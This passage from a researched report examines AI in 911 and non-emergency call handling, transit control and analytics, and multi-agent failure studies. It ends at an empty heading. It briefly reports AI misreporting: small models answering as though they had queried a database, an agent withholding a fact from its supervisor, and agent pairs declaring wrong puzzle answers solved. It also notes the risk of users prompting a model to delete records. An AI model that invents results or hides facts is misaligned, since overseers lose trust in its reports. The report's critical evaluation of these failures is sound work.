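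Even a careful reviewer could miss the most dangerous error, because a recording in which the caller says "yes" and hangs up sounds the same whether the caller saw the known crash or a different one around the corner. To tell them apart, the reviewer would have to compare the call with incidents discovered later in the same area, and the agency's published answers do not mention this check. A clean audit of a few thousand calls could also miss a rare error, and proving a very low error rate takes a very large number of calls.

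### The critics and the agency's replies

Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former helicopter paramedic, thinks the biggest danger is that a machine will mistake two incidents for one. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), he recalls a crew that was treating a badly injured person when someone called about a similar injury nearby. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident. Then someone wondered why anybody would report it 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead, and they discovered there had been a second crash.

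Wood doubts that software would have worked this out. The people also got it wrong at first, but they corrected themselves by thinking about the timing. The New Orleans rule, as OPCD describes it, considers only staff availability, distance and the caller's answer. One simple improvement might be to send calls about a crash to a person once the crash is more than, say, 15 minutes old.

The system's most troubling case came during the Bourbon Street attack of 1 January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd. According to Fasold in Government Technology, the system answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and for about 20 seconds the centre's records listed the attack as a hit-and-run crash. The mistake was brief, and a human call-taker might also have made it after hearing that a truck had hit people and kept going.

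Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the agency's assurances. Vise said that callers reporting violent crimes or life-threatening emergencies will always hear a human voice first. The software can't guarantee this, because it picks calls by location before the caller speaks. It is also unclear how the first calls about the attack could have met the condition that the centre already knew about a crash nearby.

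Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, argues that a single error on a 911 call puts someone's life at risk. Fasold seems to agree. In Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), he says that an error on the 311 line would be an inconvenience, whereas on 911 "someone could die". He says his agency will never take that chance, although it already takes a small one whenever a "yes" ends in a hang-up.

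A better defence of the system is that the alternative is also dangerous. The AI answers only when every call-taker is busy, so without it callers would wait on hold, including anyone having a heart attack. Lalka's standard of no errors would also rule out putting callers on hold. It would be more useful to compare the number of emergencies the AI misses with the number that would have waited too long without it, but the agency has published neither figure.

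Another critic, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US research and advocacy group, warns of "mission creep" towards machines that handle 911 calls entirely. OPCD replies that it will not use the tool for any other kind of 911 call until it can ensure that the tool works. The agency is trying it on other clusters of calls, but only in a test environment.

Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, computer scientists at Tulane, point out that nobody explicitly tells callers they are talking to a machine, which is partly a legal matter. Mattei is otherwise fairly relaxed about "very well-contained applications" like this one. Some of the public anger in August 2026 came from a Shreveport Times headline, since corrected, that wrongly said New Orleans would use AI to answer 911 calls "instead of a human".

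### Norfolk, Snohomish County and San Diego County

AI systems on non-emergency lines have to handle a much wider range of calls, about anything from a missing dog to a stolen bicycle. They appeal to centres because the same people usually answer both emergency and non-emergency calls. A dispatcher in Norfolk, Virginia, may take a call about a cardiac arrest, then one about an uncollected rubbish bin, then one about a house fire.

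Norfolk's system, which comes from Amazon, went live at the end of September 2026. Steven Summerlin, who manages the city's 911 centre, told WTKR that the system draws only on the city's web pages and on documents that staff wrote about local procedures. When an answer is wrong or missing, staff can update those documents within minutes. Callers can ask for a person. The system speaks only English for now.

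Summerlin says the AI handles over 40 percent of non-emergency calls. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports a smaller reduction, with staff having about a third fewer of these calls to answer. Either reduction would be a real help to a centre that has received more than 100,000 such calls so far this year. Summerlin also hopes that emergency responses will become faster, but he gave WTKR no data to show this.

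Snohomish County, near Seattle, has used a voice assistant called Ava since 2024. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* says Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls, but doesn't give a source for the number or say how many of those callers still reached a dispatcher.

The San Diego County Sheriff's Office has the smallest share of automated calls and the best-documented preparation. According to Police1, staff spent six months testing a system from the company Hyper before its launch in March 2026. They gave it tens of thousands of recorded calls to teach it local speech and place names, and then tried to confuse it. Once it rarely needed correction, they let it answer real calls for five minutes at a time, then ten minutes, then a few hours, with staff ready to step in. It ran 24 hours a day only after it had handled the 12 busiest hours of the day.

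The office prepared its own people less well. Some dispatchers thought they would need the machine's permission to send a deputy.

| Centre and supplier | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, Carbyne | 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash | Agency, in IBTimes UK |
| New Orleans, Carbyne | 6 of every 20 calls about a crash | Vendor |
| Norfolk, Amazon | Over 40% of non-emergency calls | Agency, which receives daily reports from the vendor |
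| Snohomish County, Aurelian | Over 220,000 calls since 2024 | KIRO 7, no source given |
| Snohomish County, Aurelian | Earlier waits of 10 to 15 minutes | Agency |
| Snohomish County, Aurelian | Ava in use in about 15 states | Vendor |
| San Diego County, Hyper | Up to 20% of non-emergency calls | Police1, no source given |
| San Diego County, Hyper | Waits cut by half | Agency, still collecting data |

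These figures don't show that one product is better than another, because a centre whose callers mostly want a phone number can automate more calls than one whose callers mostly need an officer. None comes from an independent evaluation, and none shows how many emergencies the AI failed to recognise.

More centres are adopting these systems. Denver7 reports that Boulder, Colorado, plans to have AI answer every non-emergency call by the end of 2026. These calls make up 70 percent of its call volume.

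### Missed emergencies on a non-emergency line

Some people call the non-emergency number with an emergency, perhaps because they don't want to make a fuss or don't realise how serious it is. All of these centres therefore pass urgent calls to a person, but recognising those calls is difficult.

Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* retells a local television report about "Lezle", the AI system that answers calls in Craighead County, Arkansas. Lezle took close to 5,000 calls and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. But in its first days it told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, even though the county always sends an officer to a crash. Dispatcher Terra Summers said staff report such errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer.

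Lezle also transfers callers who use words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". This is a sensible backstop, but it could miss a caller who says only that her husband has gone grey and won't wake up. Wood gives harder examples. A victim of domestic violence may pretend to order a pizza because the attacker is listening, and in some places "the sugar" means diabetes. In New Orleans, neither would count as "yes", so both callers would reach a person. A system that tries to help with whatever the caller says might take the pizza order literally.

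Suppose a system takes 50,000 calls a year, about what Summerlin expects in Norfolk. If 1 call in 200 is a real emergency and the system treats 1 percent of those as routine, it would mishandle an average of 2.5 emergencies a year. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements from any city.

- emergencies: 50,000 × 1/200 = 250
- missed emergencies: 250 × 0.01 = 2.5, so two or three a year

A miss rate of 5 percent would mean 12 or 13 missed emergencies. That number depends just as much on the assumed share of calls that are emergencies, which a centre could estimate from its own recordings before buying a system.

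Two or three missed calls would barely show up in the figures that centres now publish, because the system would still have avoided this error in 99.995 percent of its calls. Norfolk's daily reports from Amazon track how often the system resolves a question without transferring the caller. If it gives someone with chest pain the opening hours of a clinic and they hang up, that call could even count as a success. Staff also review transcripts of questions that the system had difficulty answering, but this call might not be among them.

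However, the 250 callers were already at risk without the AI system, because they could have spent 10 to 15 minutes on hold in Snohomish County and 20 in San Diego County. A system that answers at once and passes 247 or 248 of them to a person could well save more lives than are lost through its mistakes, if it transfers callers quickly. San Diego County's system sends callers to the 911 queue when it has low confidence about how to help. That seems the right default, though it would not have helped the crash callers in Arkansas if their system's confidence in its answer was high.

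### Machine advice during a live emergency call

A person still answers every 911 call in Norfolk and Snohomish County, but software has begun to assist. In Norfolk, a program transcribes the call and alerts other staff to words such as "gunshot" or "not breathing". Snohomish County is testing an assistant called Cora that logs addresses and shows dispatchers relevant questions. The randomised trial of cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen found that the accuracy of such software is a poor guide to what dispatchers will do with it.

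*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran between September 2018 and December 2019, well before today's language models. Software turned each emergency call into text and estimated, second by second, the chance that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly assigned the call either to a group in which the dispatcher saw a conspicuous on-screen alert or to one in which the software recorded the time of the alert but showed nothing.

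Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once. The team randomised 5,242 calls and checked them against the Danish cardiac arrest registry. It then excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests to compare.

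Recognition was slightly higher with alerts (93.1 percent, 296 of 318) than without them (90.5 percent, 304 of 336), but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, even though the alert had usually appeared about 20 seconds earlier. Dispatchers started resuscitation instructions in 64.8 percent of calls with alerts and 61.9 percent without, which was also not a clear difference.

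The trial was less likely to find a benefit than its size suggests. The team planned it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, roughly the software's lead over dispatchers in an earlier study. But the trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and these were apparently easier for people too. Dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent of all cardiac arrests but 90.5 percent of the flagged ones without help, so perfect use of the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better. The alerts may have helped a little, but much less than one might have expected from the software's accuracy.

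Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests in the alert group, even though the correct answer was on the screen in every one of those calls. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say that they should have trained the dispatchers better. Inadequate training may be part of the explanation, but *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no reasons for its predictions, so a dispatcher could not check an alert against what the caller had said.

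The false alerts probably explain more of this, because someone who has seen four wrong alerts for every right one has good reason to trust what they hear over an alert.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened across all the calls in the study if dispatchers had followed every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7 percent. That is 28 extra ambulances for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. Many services would probably accept this when demand is low, but it is less obviously right when every ambulance is out.

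The Copenhagen dispatchers kept to their own judgement when the machine was right, which is the opposite mistake to automation bias. Both mistakes may come from the sensible habit of trusting a machine as far as its record deserves. If so, staff will learn to ignore a tool that raises many false alarms and to stop checking one that is nearly always right.

The later trial, on who should get an ambulance first, had a more encouraging result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied times at two sites in Sweden when more patients needed ambulances than were available. The patients were all adults whom a nurse had already judged low priority. For a randomly chosen half of them, dispatchers also had a computer's estimate of the risk that the patient would get worse. The estimates raised the share of correct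 choices by about six percentage points, though Lee and colleagues warn of a high risk of bias.

If the gain is real, there are two plausible reasons why advice helped here and not in Copenhagen. Without the scores, the Swedish dispatchers chose correctly less than two thirds of the time, so they had much more room to improve. They also already had to rank their patients, and even an imprecise risk score is useful for that. The Copenhagen alert, by contrast, interrupted dispatchers mid-call and was usually wrong.

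## AI agents in bus scheduling and control

Transit agencies use AI more for answering passengers than for running buses. In a survey of 32 member agencies by the American Public Transportation Association, the US industry body, the most common uses were customer support and customer analytics (APTA, 2026). Operations rank high only if the count includes planned projects, with 15 agencies (47 percent) either using AI there or planning to. The sample is small, and agencies interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

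The survey covers machine learning of every kind, and its examples from operations are fairly conventional. Riverside Transit Agency in California tried a tool that sends detours to drivers and passengers through several channels at once. Prairie Hills Transit in South Dakota uses software to assign vehicles and schedule drivers, which staff used to do with handwritten notes. An agent built on a language model could in principle do anything from analysing last year's crowding to turning a late bus around, but most of the published evidence is about analysis.

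### A manager's question about Line 1637

Salvador, a Brazilian city of nearly 3 million people, has almost 400 transit lines and about 3,000 stops. Its operators collect far more data than their managers can easily use, because anything missing from the standard dashboards requires someone who can write a database query. In *An Agentic System for LLM-Driven Public Transportation Analytics*, Borges, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SUNTInsight, which writes these queries. It is a single agent with three tools, though they call it a "complete Agentic AI system".

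In the main example, a manager types a request for data on bus line 1637 on 5 March, between 7 and 8 a.m. The program sends the request and a description of the database tables to a language model. The model can answer directly, which is enough for a question about what the data contains, or call one of three tools. The first filters the dashboard, the second answers specific questions, such as how much crowding varies between the stops in one district, and the third clears all the filters.

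The request about Line 1637 requires the filter. The model writes an SQL database query that matches passenger records to trips and keeps those with the right line, date and hour. The program runs the query, stores the result in a temporary table, and draws every chart from that table using queries the developers wrote in advance. The model therefore chooses the records but doesn't calculate anything. This is a sensible division of work, but a wrong filter makes every chart wrong in the same way, so comparing the charts won't reveal the mistake.

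The model does more when the question is specific. It writes the whole query, including any calculation, then puts the returned result into words. In both cases the screen shows the query next to the answer.

For Line 1637, the query returned 428 records from 103 stops. If each record describes one bus at one stop, about four buses served each stop in that hour, or one every 14 minutes. Average occupancy was very high, but a chart by neighbourhood showed that the buses were fairly empty at the first stops and full further along.

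### From a crowded section to a short turn

Borges and colleagues prefer measures for the crowded section of the line, such as short turns or closer control of headways, and conclude that adding buses to the whole line would be the wrong response. The short turns would be part of the timetable, with some buses covering only the busy part of the route.

Suppose a round trip takes 120 minutes and a bus comes every 15 minutes. The line then needs 120/15 = 8 buses, and doubling service on the whole line would take another 8. If the crowded section takes 40 minutes there and back, doubling service on that section alone would take 40/15 ≈ 2.7, or 3 extra buses. The saving is similar on any line where only a short stretch is crowded.

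Borges and colleagues also argue that adding buses to the whole line is "unlikely to fix localized peaks". That seems too strong, because doubling the number of buses would relieve the crowded section too. The better objection is that the new buses would spend most of their time on stretches that don't need them.

The charts lack information a planner would need. They cover one hour of one day, and they show how full the buses were but not how many passengers travel past the point where a bus would turn back. Those passengers would have to change or wait for a bus that goes further. Borges and colleagues also don't report a trial of the short turns or compare their cost with that of other measures. They say in their abstract that SUNTInsight recommended these strategies, but the case study contains only charts and the researchers' own reasoning from the charts.

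The occupancy figures are estimates too. Occupancy after a given stop is the number of people who have boarded so far minus the number who have got off. The documentation of SUNT, the dataset behind the system, lists boardings and "inferred alighting", so software has estimated where people got off. If it places ten passengers' exits five stops too late, the bus looks ten people fuller than it was over those five stops. An agency would be wise to have someone count passengers before it moves any buses.

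### Missing queries and wrong queries

The developers run SUNTInsight on their own server, so they looked for a language model small enough to run there cheaply. They first tried two models, with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Both could hold a simple conversation, but they often failed to call the database tool and answered as though they had. A manager could therefore have received an invented occupancy figure in the same format as a real one.

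Two models with 14 and 24 billion parameters were also inconsistent, while two with 32 billion called the tools reliably. The developers chose OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has 20 billion parameters and did about as well as the larger pair on basic tool use, so size can't be the whole explanation. Borges and colleagues give no failure rates, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these. But an agency that wants to keep its data on its own machines may well end up with a small model. Ordinary code can catch this failure by checking whether a query ran before it displays any answer that contains data.

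A query that runs but selects the wrong records is harder to catch. Trip numbers in Salvador's data repeat from one day to the next, so a query must match trips by both number and date. If the model left out the date, the query would still run, but it could count the same bus many times or include buses from another line. The query that Borges and colleagues print uses both number and date.

They do not measure how often SUNTInsight's queries are correct, but tests of similar systems give some idea. Li, Wang and colleagues (not the DispatchMAS developers) review these tests in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026). One system's accuracy on 100 questions about published timetables rose from 74 to 90 percent when its developers gave the model examples and let it retry after error messages. Another system, for road traffic data, answered 80 percent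 of 50 questions flawlessly, against 44 percent for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Newer models would probably do better. Still, error messages help only with queries that fail to run, not with those that run but return a wrong answer.

Showing the query helps a manager who can read SQL, but Borges and colleagues designed the system for people who can't. Both the date and the hours in the Salvador example have been misreported. The query selects 5 March 2024 from a dataset that runs from March 2024 to March 2025, but PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Transit Data Into More Targeted Decisions* (2026) gives the year as 2026. A caption in the original paper gives the hours as 5 to 7 instead of 7 to 8. A sentence above the charts stating the date, hours and bus line in plain words would help more than the SQL, provided that ordinary code produced it from the query.

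Running queries written by a model also creates a security risk, since a user could try to get the model to delete records. The developers' main protection is a database account that can read the transit data but not change it. The account can write only to the chat log and to a counter of how often users look at each record. This is much stronger than an instruction in the prompt because it blocks changes to the transit data whatever query the model writes. It does not prevent wrong answers or stop an inefficient query from slowing the database down for everyone. The system also logs each prompt, query and error so developers can look for mistakes afterwards.

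### Advice in the control room, or automatic instructions

SUNTInsight works with past data, but controllers have to deal with buses that are late now. The MIT Transit Lab is developing the Public Transit Intelligence Hub for this purpose, with $2.1 million from Google over three years. According to Mass Transit's *MIT Transit Lab to develop AI hub for public transportation agencies*, the hub will combine predictive models, optimisation software and a language model in one display for control-room staff. For example, the predictive models might forecast a twelve-minute delay to a bus, while the optimiser compares responses and the language model passes on that the police expect to reopen the road in five minutes.

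Staff will make the decisions. Awad Abdelhalim, the project's technical lead, says the goal "isn't to automate those decisions" but to give the people who make them the best possible information. Jinhua Zhao, who leads the project with him, thinks the hard part is institutional, including whether staff trust the system. The project has no results yet, and any results will be hard to interpret because, as Abdelhalim says, most real operational tasks lack a single correct answer. If a controller rejects the hub's proposal and the line recovers, nobody will know whether the proposal would have worked better.

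Via, a transit software company, goes further than MIT in automating small corrections. Its Fixed Route product handles routine early and late running automatically, the company told Mass Transit. If a bus is early, for instance, the driver can get an instruction in the app to hold at the next stop. Larger disruptions go to a dispatcher. Via's approach therefore differs from MIT's mainly in routine cases, since both leave difficult ones to people.

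Holding an early bus is a good candidate for automation. It delays passengers by only a minute or two, the driver can see if there is a reason not to wait, and a simple rule is enough to trigger it. Via does not claim that a language model is involved. But the rule can do harm when several buses are early at once. If the bus behind is also early, holding the first lets the second catch up, and the two arrive together. Ten early buses on one route might mean that someone has loaded the wrong timetable, and the software would then send ten wrong instructions. An agency would need to know how Via distinguishes a routine delay from a disruption, which is not in the announcement.

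Via also advertises that planners can publish a finished schedule to dispatchers with one click, without the usual manual handover. This removes copying errors, but it also removes a chance for a dispatcher to notice that the schedule is unworkable, as Louisville's school-bus schedule proved to be on its first day in 2023.

### What vendors offer

Other vendors now sell agents that cover more of the work. METRO Magazine (2026) reports that Optibus calls its new agent the first built specifically for public transport and says it helps with scheduling, driver assignments and real-time decisions. Sustainable Bus' *Optibus launches “Optibus Agent”, artificial intelligence for public transport* gives examples of questions staff can ask it, such as which services start after 10 a.m. or why a schedule includes more overtime.

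The overtime question is harder to answer than it looks because an optimiser produces a schedule without reasons for it. Finding out whether a particular rule caused the overtime means removing the rule, rerunning the optimiser and comparing the two schedules. An agent that only read the finished schedule could give a plausible but wrong answer, so a buyer should ask Optibus whether its agent runs this comparison.

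Mass Transit's *Trapeze MPS introduces fixed-route scheduling platform at APTA EXPO 2026* (2026) describes a Trapeze product that keeps its language assistant separate from its scheduling tools. An optimiser looks for savings, a validation program checks schedules while staff build them, and the assistant answers plain-language questions about the data. In Mass Transit's *Spare unveils AI platform for integrated operations management*, the company Spare describes agents that can carry out work in several connected systems. Each agency decides which actions to allow and when a person must approve them. Spare says usage grew 2,247 percent between March and August, but without a starting figure, the percentage doesn't show how widely the agents are used.

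Transit Technologies (2026) makes the boldest promises, saying its "autonomous agents" will improve punctuality, safety and staff performance. So far the product is available only to selected customers, mainly campuses and specialised services, but the company plans a wider release to public agencies later in 2026. None of these vendors has published a controlled comparison that shows what its agents add.

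Actual users are easier to find for data-analysis tools. Greater Dayton's transit authority in Ohio is testing a plain-language tool for ridership and fare data, according to Mass Transit's *Masabi launches AI Labs incubator*. Gulf News' *Dubai RTA deploys AI-powered dashboards to improve bus services* describes AI dashboards that Dubai's bus control centre uses every day to predict cancelled trips and track early departures, which have reportedly fallen by more than 68 percent. These tasks don't require a language model.

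### One late bus and four agents

A team of agents would be most useful in a disruption, when a controller has to consider buses, passengers and drivers at the same time. Suppose a route has a bus every 15 minutes, and a passenger falls ill on bus 2, which waits half an hour for an ambulance. Buses can turn around at Market Square, ten minutes before the eastern terminus.

Bus 1 is due to leave Market Square for the city centre at 12:15, bus 2 at 12:30 and bus 3 at 12:45. Bus 2 is still travelling away from the centre and will reach the square at 12:10. If nobody intervenes, it will continue to the terminus, where its driver takes a 30-minute break, and return to the square at 13:00, at the same time as bus 4. People who have just missed bus 1 will then wait half an hour for bus 3.

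An orchestrator could divide the problem like this:

| Agent | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Bus positions, timetable, turning places | Turn bus 2 at Market Square and send it back at 12:30 |
| Demand | Ticket records and estimated loads | 9 people on board have to change; about 40 will benefit |
| Driver hours | Duty records and break rules | Whether the driver may leave at 12:30 |
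| Passenger information | The approved plan | Messages for the bus, the stops and the app |

The short turn looks excellent to the first two agents. It splits the 30-minute gap into two 15-minute gaps. The nine passengers can change to bus 4, which reaches the square at about the same time on its way out. Stops beyond the square are hardly worse off, since they have a half-hour gap either way.

But the driver started work at 7:30. If the law requires an uninterrupted break of at least 30 minutes that begins within five hours of starting work, the break must begin by 12:30. The driver can stop at 12:10, but leaving at 12:30 would cut the break to 20 minutes, and the trip into the city takes another 50. The plan would restore the headway, but it would break the law and put a tired driver in charge of a full bus.

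If passengers arrive at a steady rate, their average wait is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the sum of the gaps. Squaring accounts for the fact that more people arrive during a long gap and that they also wait longer. Between 12:15 and 12:45, the options at Market Square compare as follows:

| Option | Gaps (minutes) | Average wait | Driver's break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 15 minutes | Legal |
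| Turn back, leave at 12:30 | 15 and 15 | 7.5 minutes | Illegal |
| Turn back, leave at 12:40 | 25 and 5 | 10.8 minutes | Legal |
| Turn back, relief driver leaves at 12:30 | 15 and 15 | 7.5 minutes | Legal, if a relief driver is available |

For example, leaving at 12:40 gives (25² + 5²)/(2 × 30) ≈ 10.8. This still achieves more than half of the possible improvement, and a relief driver would achieve all of it. A controller might prefer either option, but an orchestrator that combined only the first two agents' answers would propose the illegal plan. The order of the work also matters, because if the information agent announces a 12:30 departure before anyone has checked the driver's hours, forty people will wait for a bus that isn't coming.

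### Why an optimiser should check the break

The driver-hours agent could be a language model that reads the rules and the duty record. It would probably get this case right. But it might add the driver's 20 minutes at Market Square to the 10 minutes spent waiting for the ambulance, and report a 30-minute break. The explanation would sound reasonable, and a busy controller could easily accept it.

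Conventional software treats the break as a constraint, a condition that every solution must meet. Let *d* be the number of minutes after 12:15 at which bus 2 leaves. The optimiser minimises

*d*² + (30 − *d*)²

subject to *d* ≥ 25, because the driver's break can't end before 12:40. Without the constraint, the best value is 15, which gives the 12:30 departure. With it, the best value is 25. The software can't trade the break against shorter waits, and it returns the same answer every time.

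The transport review by Li and colleagues contains some evidence that language models need this kind of check. In a test with more than 7,000 route-planning requests, a system using Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 84 percent, but only 69 percent of its final plans were valid. In another system, a model wrote programs to solve difficult delivery-routing problems. About 47 percent of the programs succeeded, against 15 percent for a competing method, and specialised solvers were often much faster on standard problems. Newer models may already score better, but a computer can check a break in almost no time, so there is little reason to accept any error rate here.

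Li and colleagues also distinguish an independent check from a model's review of its own plan. A second language model with the same instructions and data may well repeat the first one's mistake. A language model can still help before the check, for example by turning a controller's request to "get something back to the centre before the school lets out" into a problem the optimiser can solve.

The optimiser applies only the rules that someone has entered, and only to the data it receives. If an agent passes on the driver's start time as 8:30 instead of 7:30, the optimiser will calculate that the break can begin as late as 13:30 and approve the 12:30 departure. The start time should therefore come from the duty records without passing through a language model.

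### No published test on live bus service

The review covers literature up to 31 August 2026 and sorts 127 reports on language models in transport operations by how far testing had progressed. In 97, researchers compared results with a defined reference, either offline or in simulation. Another 26 demonstrated a working system without such a comparison, and SUNTInsight is at roughly the same stage. Three reports described only a design, one covered a limited live pilot, and none documented a language model in sustained routine use.

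The pilot concerned traffic signals, not buses. A model proposed signal plans for ten intersections during weekday evening peaks, in alternating weeks over six weeks, and experts approved the routine plans. Average queues were about 9 percent shorter than under manual control (31.3 against 34.5, unit not reported). The developers did not adjust for differences in traffic between the weeks, so the improvement may not have come from the model.

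The public transport studies in the review mostly cover systems that answer questions about published timetables, predict how passengers react to delays or suggest alternative routes. Li and colleagues list live tracking and schedule interventions as untested. In one study of nine invented disruptions, GPT-4 scored 0.78 for suggesting routes that connected, and a Gemini model scored 0.11. Both models are now old, and even a perfect score would not show that an agent can safely turn back a bus carrying passengers.

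The review relied on one literature database and English search terms, so it may have missed some work, and vendors may have run tests they never published. But an agency that wants to buy an agent for its control room has little independent evidence and little guidance on how to produce its own. The US Transportation Research Board (TRB) notes in a plan for a new study of AI risks in transit that no existing research gives agencies a comprehensive guide to buying, testing and managing these systems.

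## What goes wrong when language-model agents work together

Nobody has published a test of agents on live bus service, so a city has to rely on evidence from other kinds of work. Researchers have recorded thousands of runs in which agents worked together on programming, mathematics, puzzles and exam questions. The results can't show how often a team of agents would send a bus or an ambulance the wrong way. They are more useful for learning which mistakes recur and whether several agents do better than one.

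### Fourteen kinds of failure

Much of the later work starts from a catalogue of failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected logs of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play roles in a software company. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Qwen and Code Llama, all older than what a city would buy today. Annotators studied 150 of the logs closely and sorted the failures they found into 14 modes in three groups.

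| Group | Share of failures | Examples | Possible case in a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent ignores its instructions, repeats a finished step or doesn't stop when it should | An agent asks a caller for the address a third time |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent withholds a fact, ignores a message or doesn't ask about an unclear one | The agent that has the height of a bridge doesn't pass it to the agent choosing detours |
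| Checking the result | 24% | The system stops too early, checks too little or approves a wrong result | A reviewing agent approves an ambulance plan because no field is empty |

In one run, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The other agent had read in the documentation that the service required a phone number, but it used the email address without telling the supervisor, and the login failed. In the study by Cemri and colleagues, withheld information accounted for under 1 percent of the failures, and failing to ask for clarification accounted for about 7 percent.

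The percentages are less certain than the categories. Human annotators agreed very well (Cohen's kappa of 0.88), but on only 15 runs. OpenAI's model o1 labelled most of the rest, and it agreed with people somewhat less (0.77). The choice of model may also affect the labels, since several models in *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, disagreed about the causes of the same failures despite using the same definitions. *MAESTRO* also found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal, so a control room couldn't rely on the software to flag failures.

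Later papers sometimes overstate what the catalogue shows. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) cite it as showing that these systems fail "in production" 41 to 87 percent of the time. Those rates come from test problems, which researchers usually choose because they are hard. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also take the catalogue as evidence that the failures are mostly due to coordination rather than the underlying models. That is only partly convincing, since an agent that ignores its instructions may be running on a weak model.

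The misalignment group is also mixed. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 runs with a failure from this group and found 39 cases in which one agent had clearly misjudged what another knew, believed or needed. In one case, a programming agent wrote the hour of a daily job as a full clock time, although the scheduler accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The testing agent checked the job's timing without first checking the format. They used strict criteria, so more of the 242 runs may have involved such a misjudgement. But better communication between agents would probably not have prevented all of the other failures.

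### What two agents lose by splitting a problem

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse two agents do than one, using 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent could mostly solve. First, one agent received the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. Then two copies of the same model received half each, so that neither could solve it alone. They sent each other messages until one of them declared an answer or they reached a limit of 50 exchanges. A program scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the team ran each combination of model and puzzle 50 times.

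The relative loss is

(score of one agent − score of the pair) / score of one agent

and it averaged 28 percent. Pairs lost 44 percent on spatial puzzles such as mazes and street maps, 24 percent on puzzles about relations such as family trees, and 15 percent on puzzles with constraints, such as scheduling meetings.

Combining two half-descriptions is difficult in itself, so Sun and colleagues also gave both halves, unmerged, to a single agent. On the spatial puzzles, an agent with the complete puzzle scored 0.75, the agent with both halves scored 0.70, and pairs scored 0.43. Most of the drop from 0.75 to 0.43 therefore came from the conversation between the agents.

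The 28 percent is an average over 11 models, several of them small and cheap. Five came from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. The strongest lost much less. One copy of GPT-5 scored 0.994 and two copies scored 0.932, about 6 percent less. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than one copy of the same model. The best models of late 2026 may well lose less than GPT-5 did.

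Pairing a strong model with a weak one removes much of this advantage. GPT-5 paired with GPT-4.1 nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model went first. If a city's bus operator and ambulance service buy their agents from different suppliers, a weak agent on one side could therefore limit how well the two services coordinate, even if the other agent is good.

### Four places where the conversations broke down

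Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four stages of the conversation. An agent may state something that appears in neither half of the puzzle, or fail to ask for a fact that only its partner has. The pair may never write down what they know together. Finally, an agent may accept its partner's answer without working through it again. Two thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these problems.

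In a street-map puzzle, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a route across a grid of 49 squares. Only one knew where the walls were, and it listed several with rows and columns swapped, which put walls where there were none. Its partner corrected some coordinates but didn't question the list of walls. The two agreed on a route that relied on this list, and the partner checked each step against the same incorrect list.

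Two copies of GPT-4o mini failed in a different way on a logic puzzle. Each had six clues, and they took turns announcing a clue and drawing a conclusion, but never asked each other for a particular fact. They declared the puzzle solved when only one of its 12 answers was right. In a maze, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro drew a combined map, planned a route through a square it had marked as a wall, and declared the answer, all in a single message, so its partner had no chance to object.

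Simple instructions recovered about 38 percent of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. Sun and colleagues told the agents to name the source of each claim, ask at least one question, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo the work before accepting an answer. The conversations took fewer turns but contained 43 percent more text, which could be a drawback in a dispatch centre, where seconds count.

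An automated judge assigned the failures to stages. It agreed fairly well with human experts on three of the stages, but less well on whether an agent had actually rechecked an answer (kappa 0.51). The puzzles are also more clearly defined than control-room problems, and they involve only two agents. Still, the comparison suggests giving one agent all the information unless there is a good reason to divide it. An ambulance service often has such a reason, because it can't share patients' details with a bus company.

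### Debates that settle on the wrong answer

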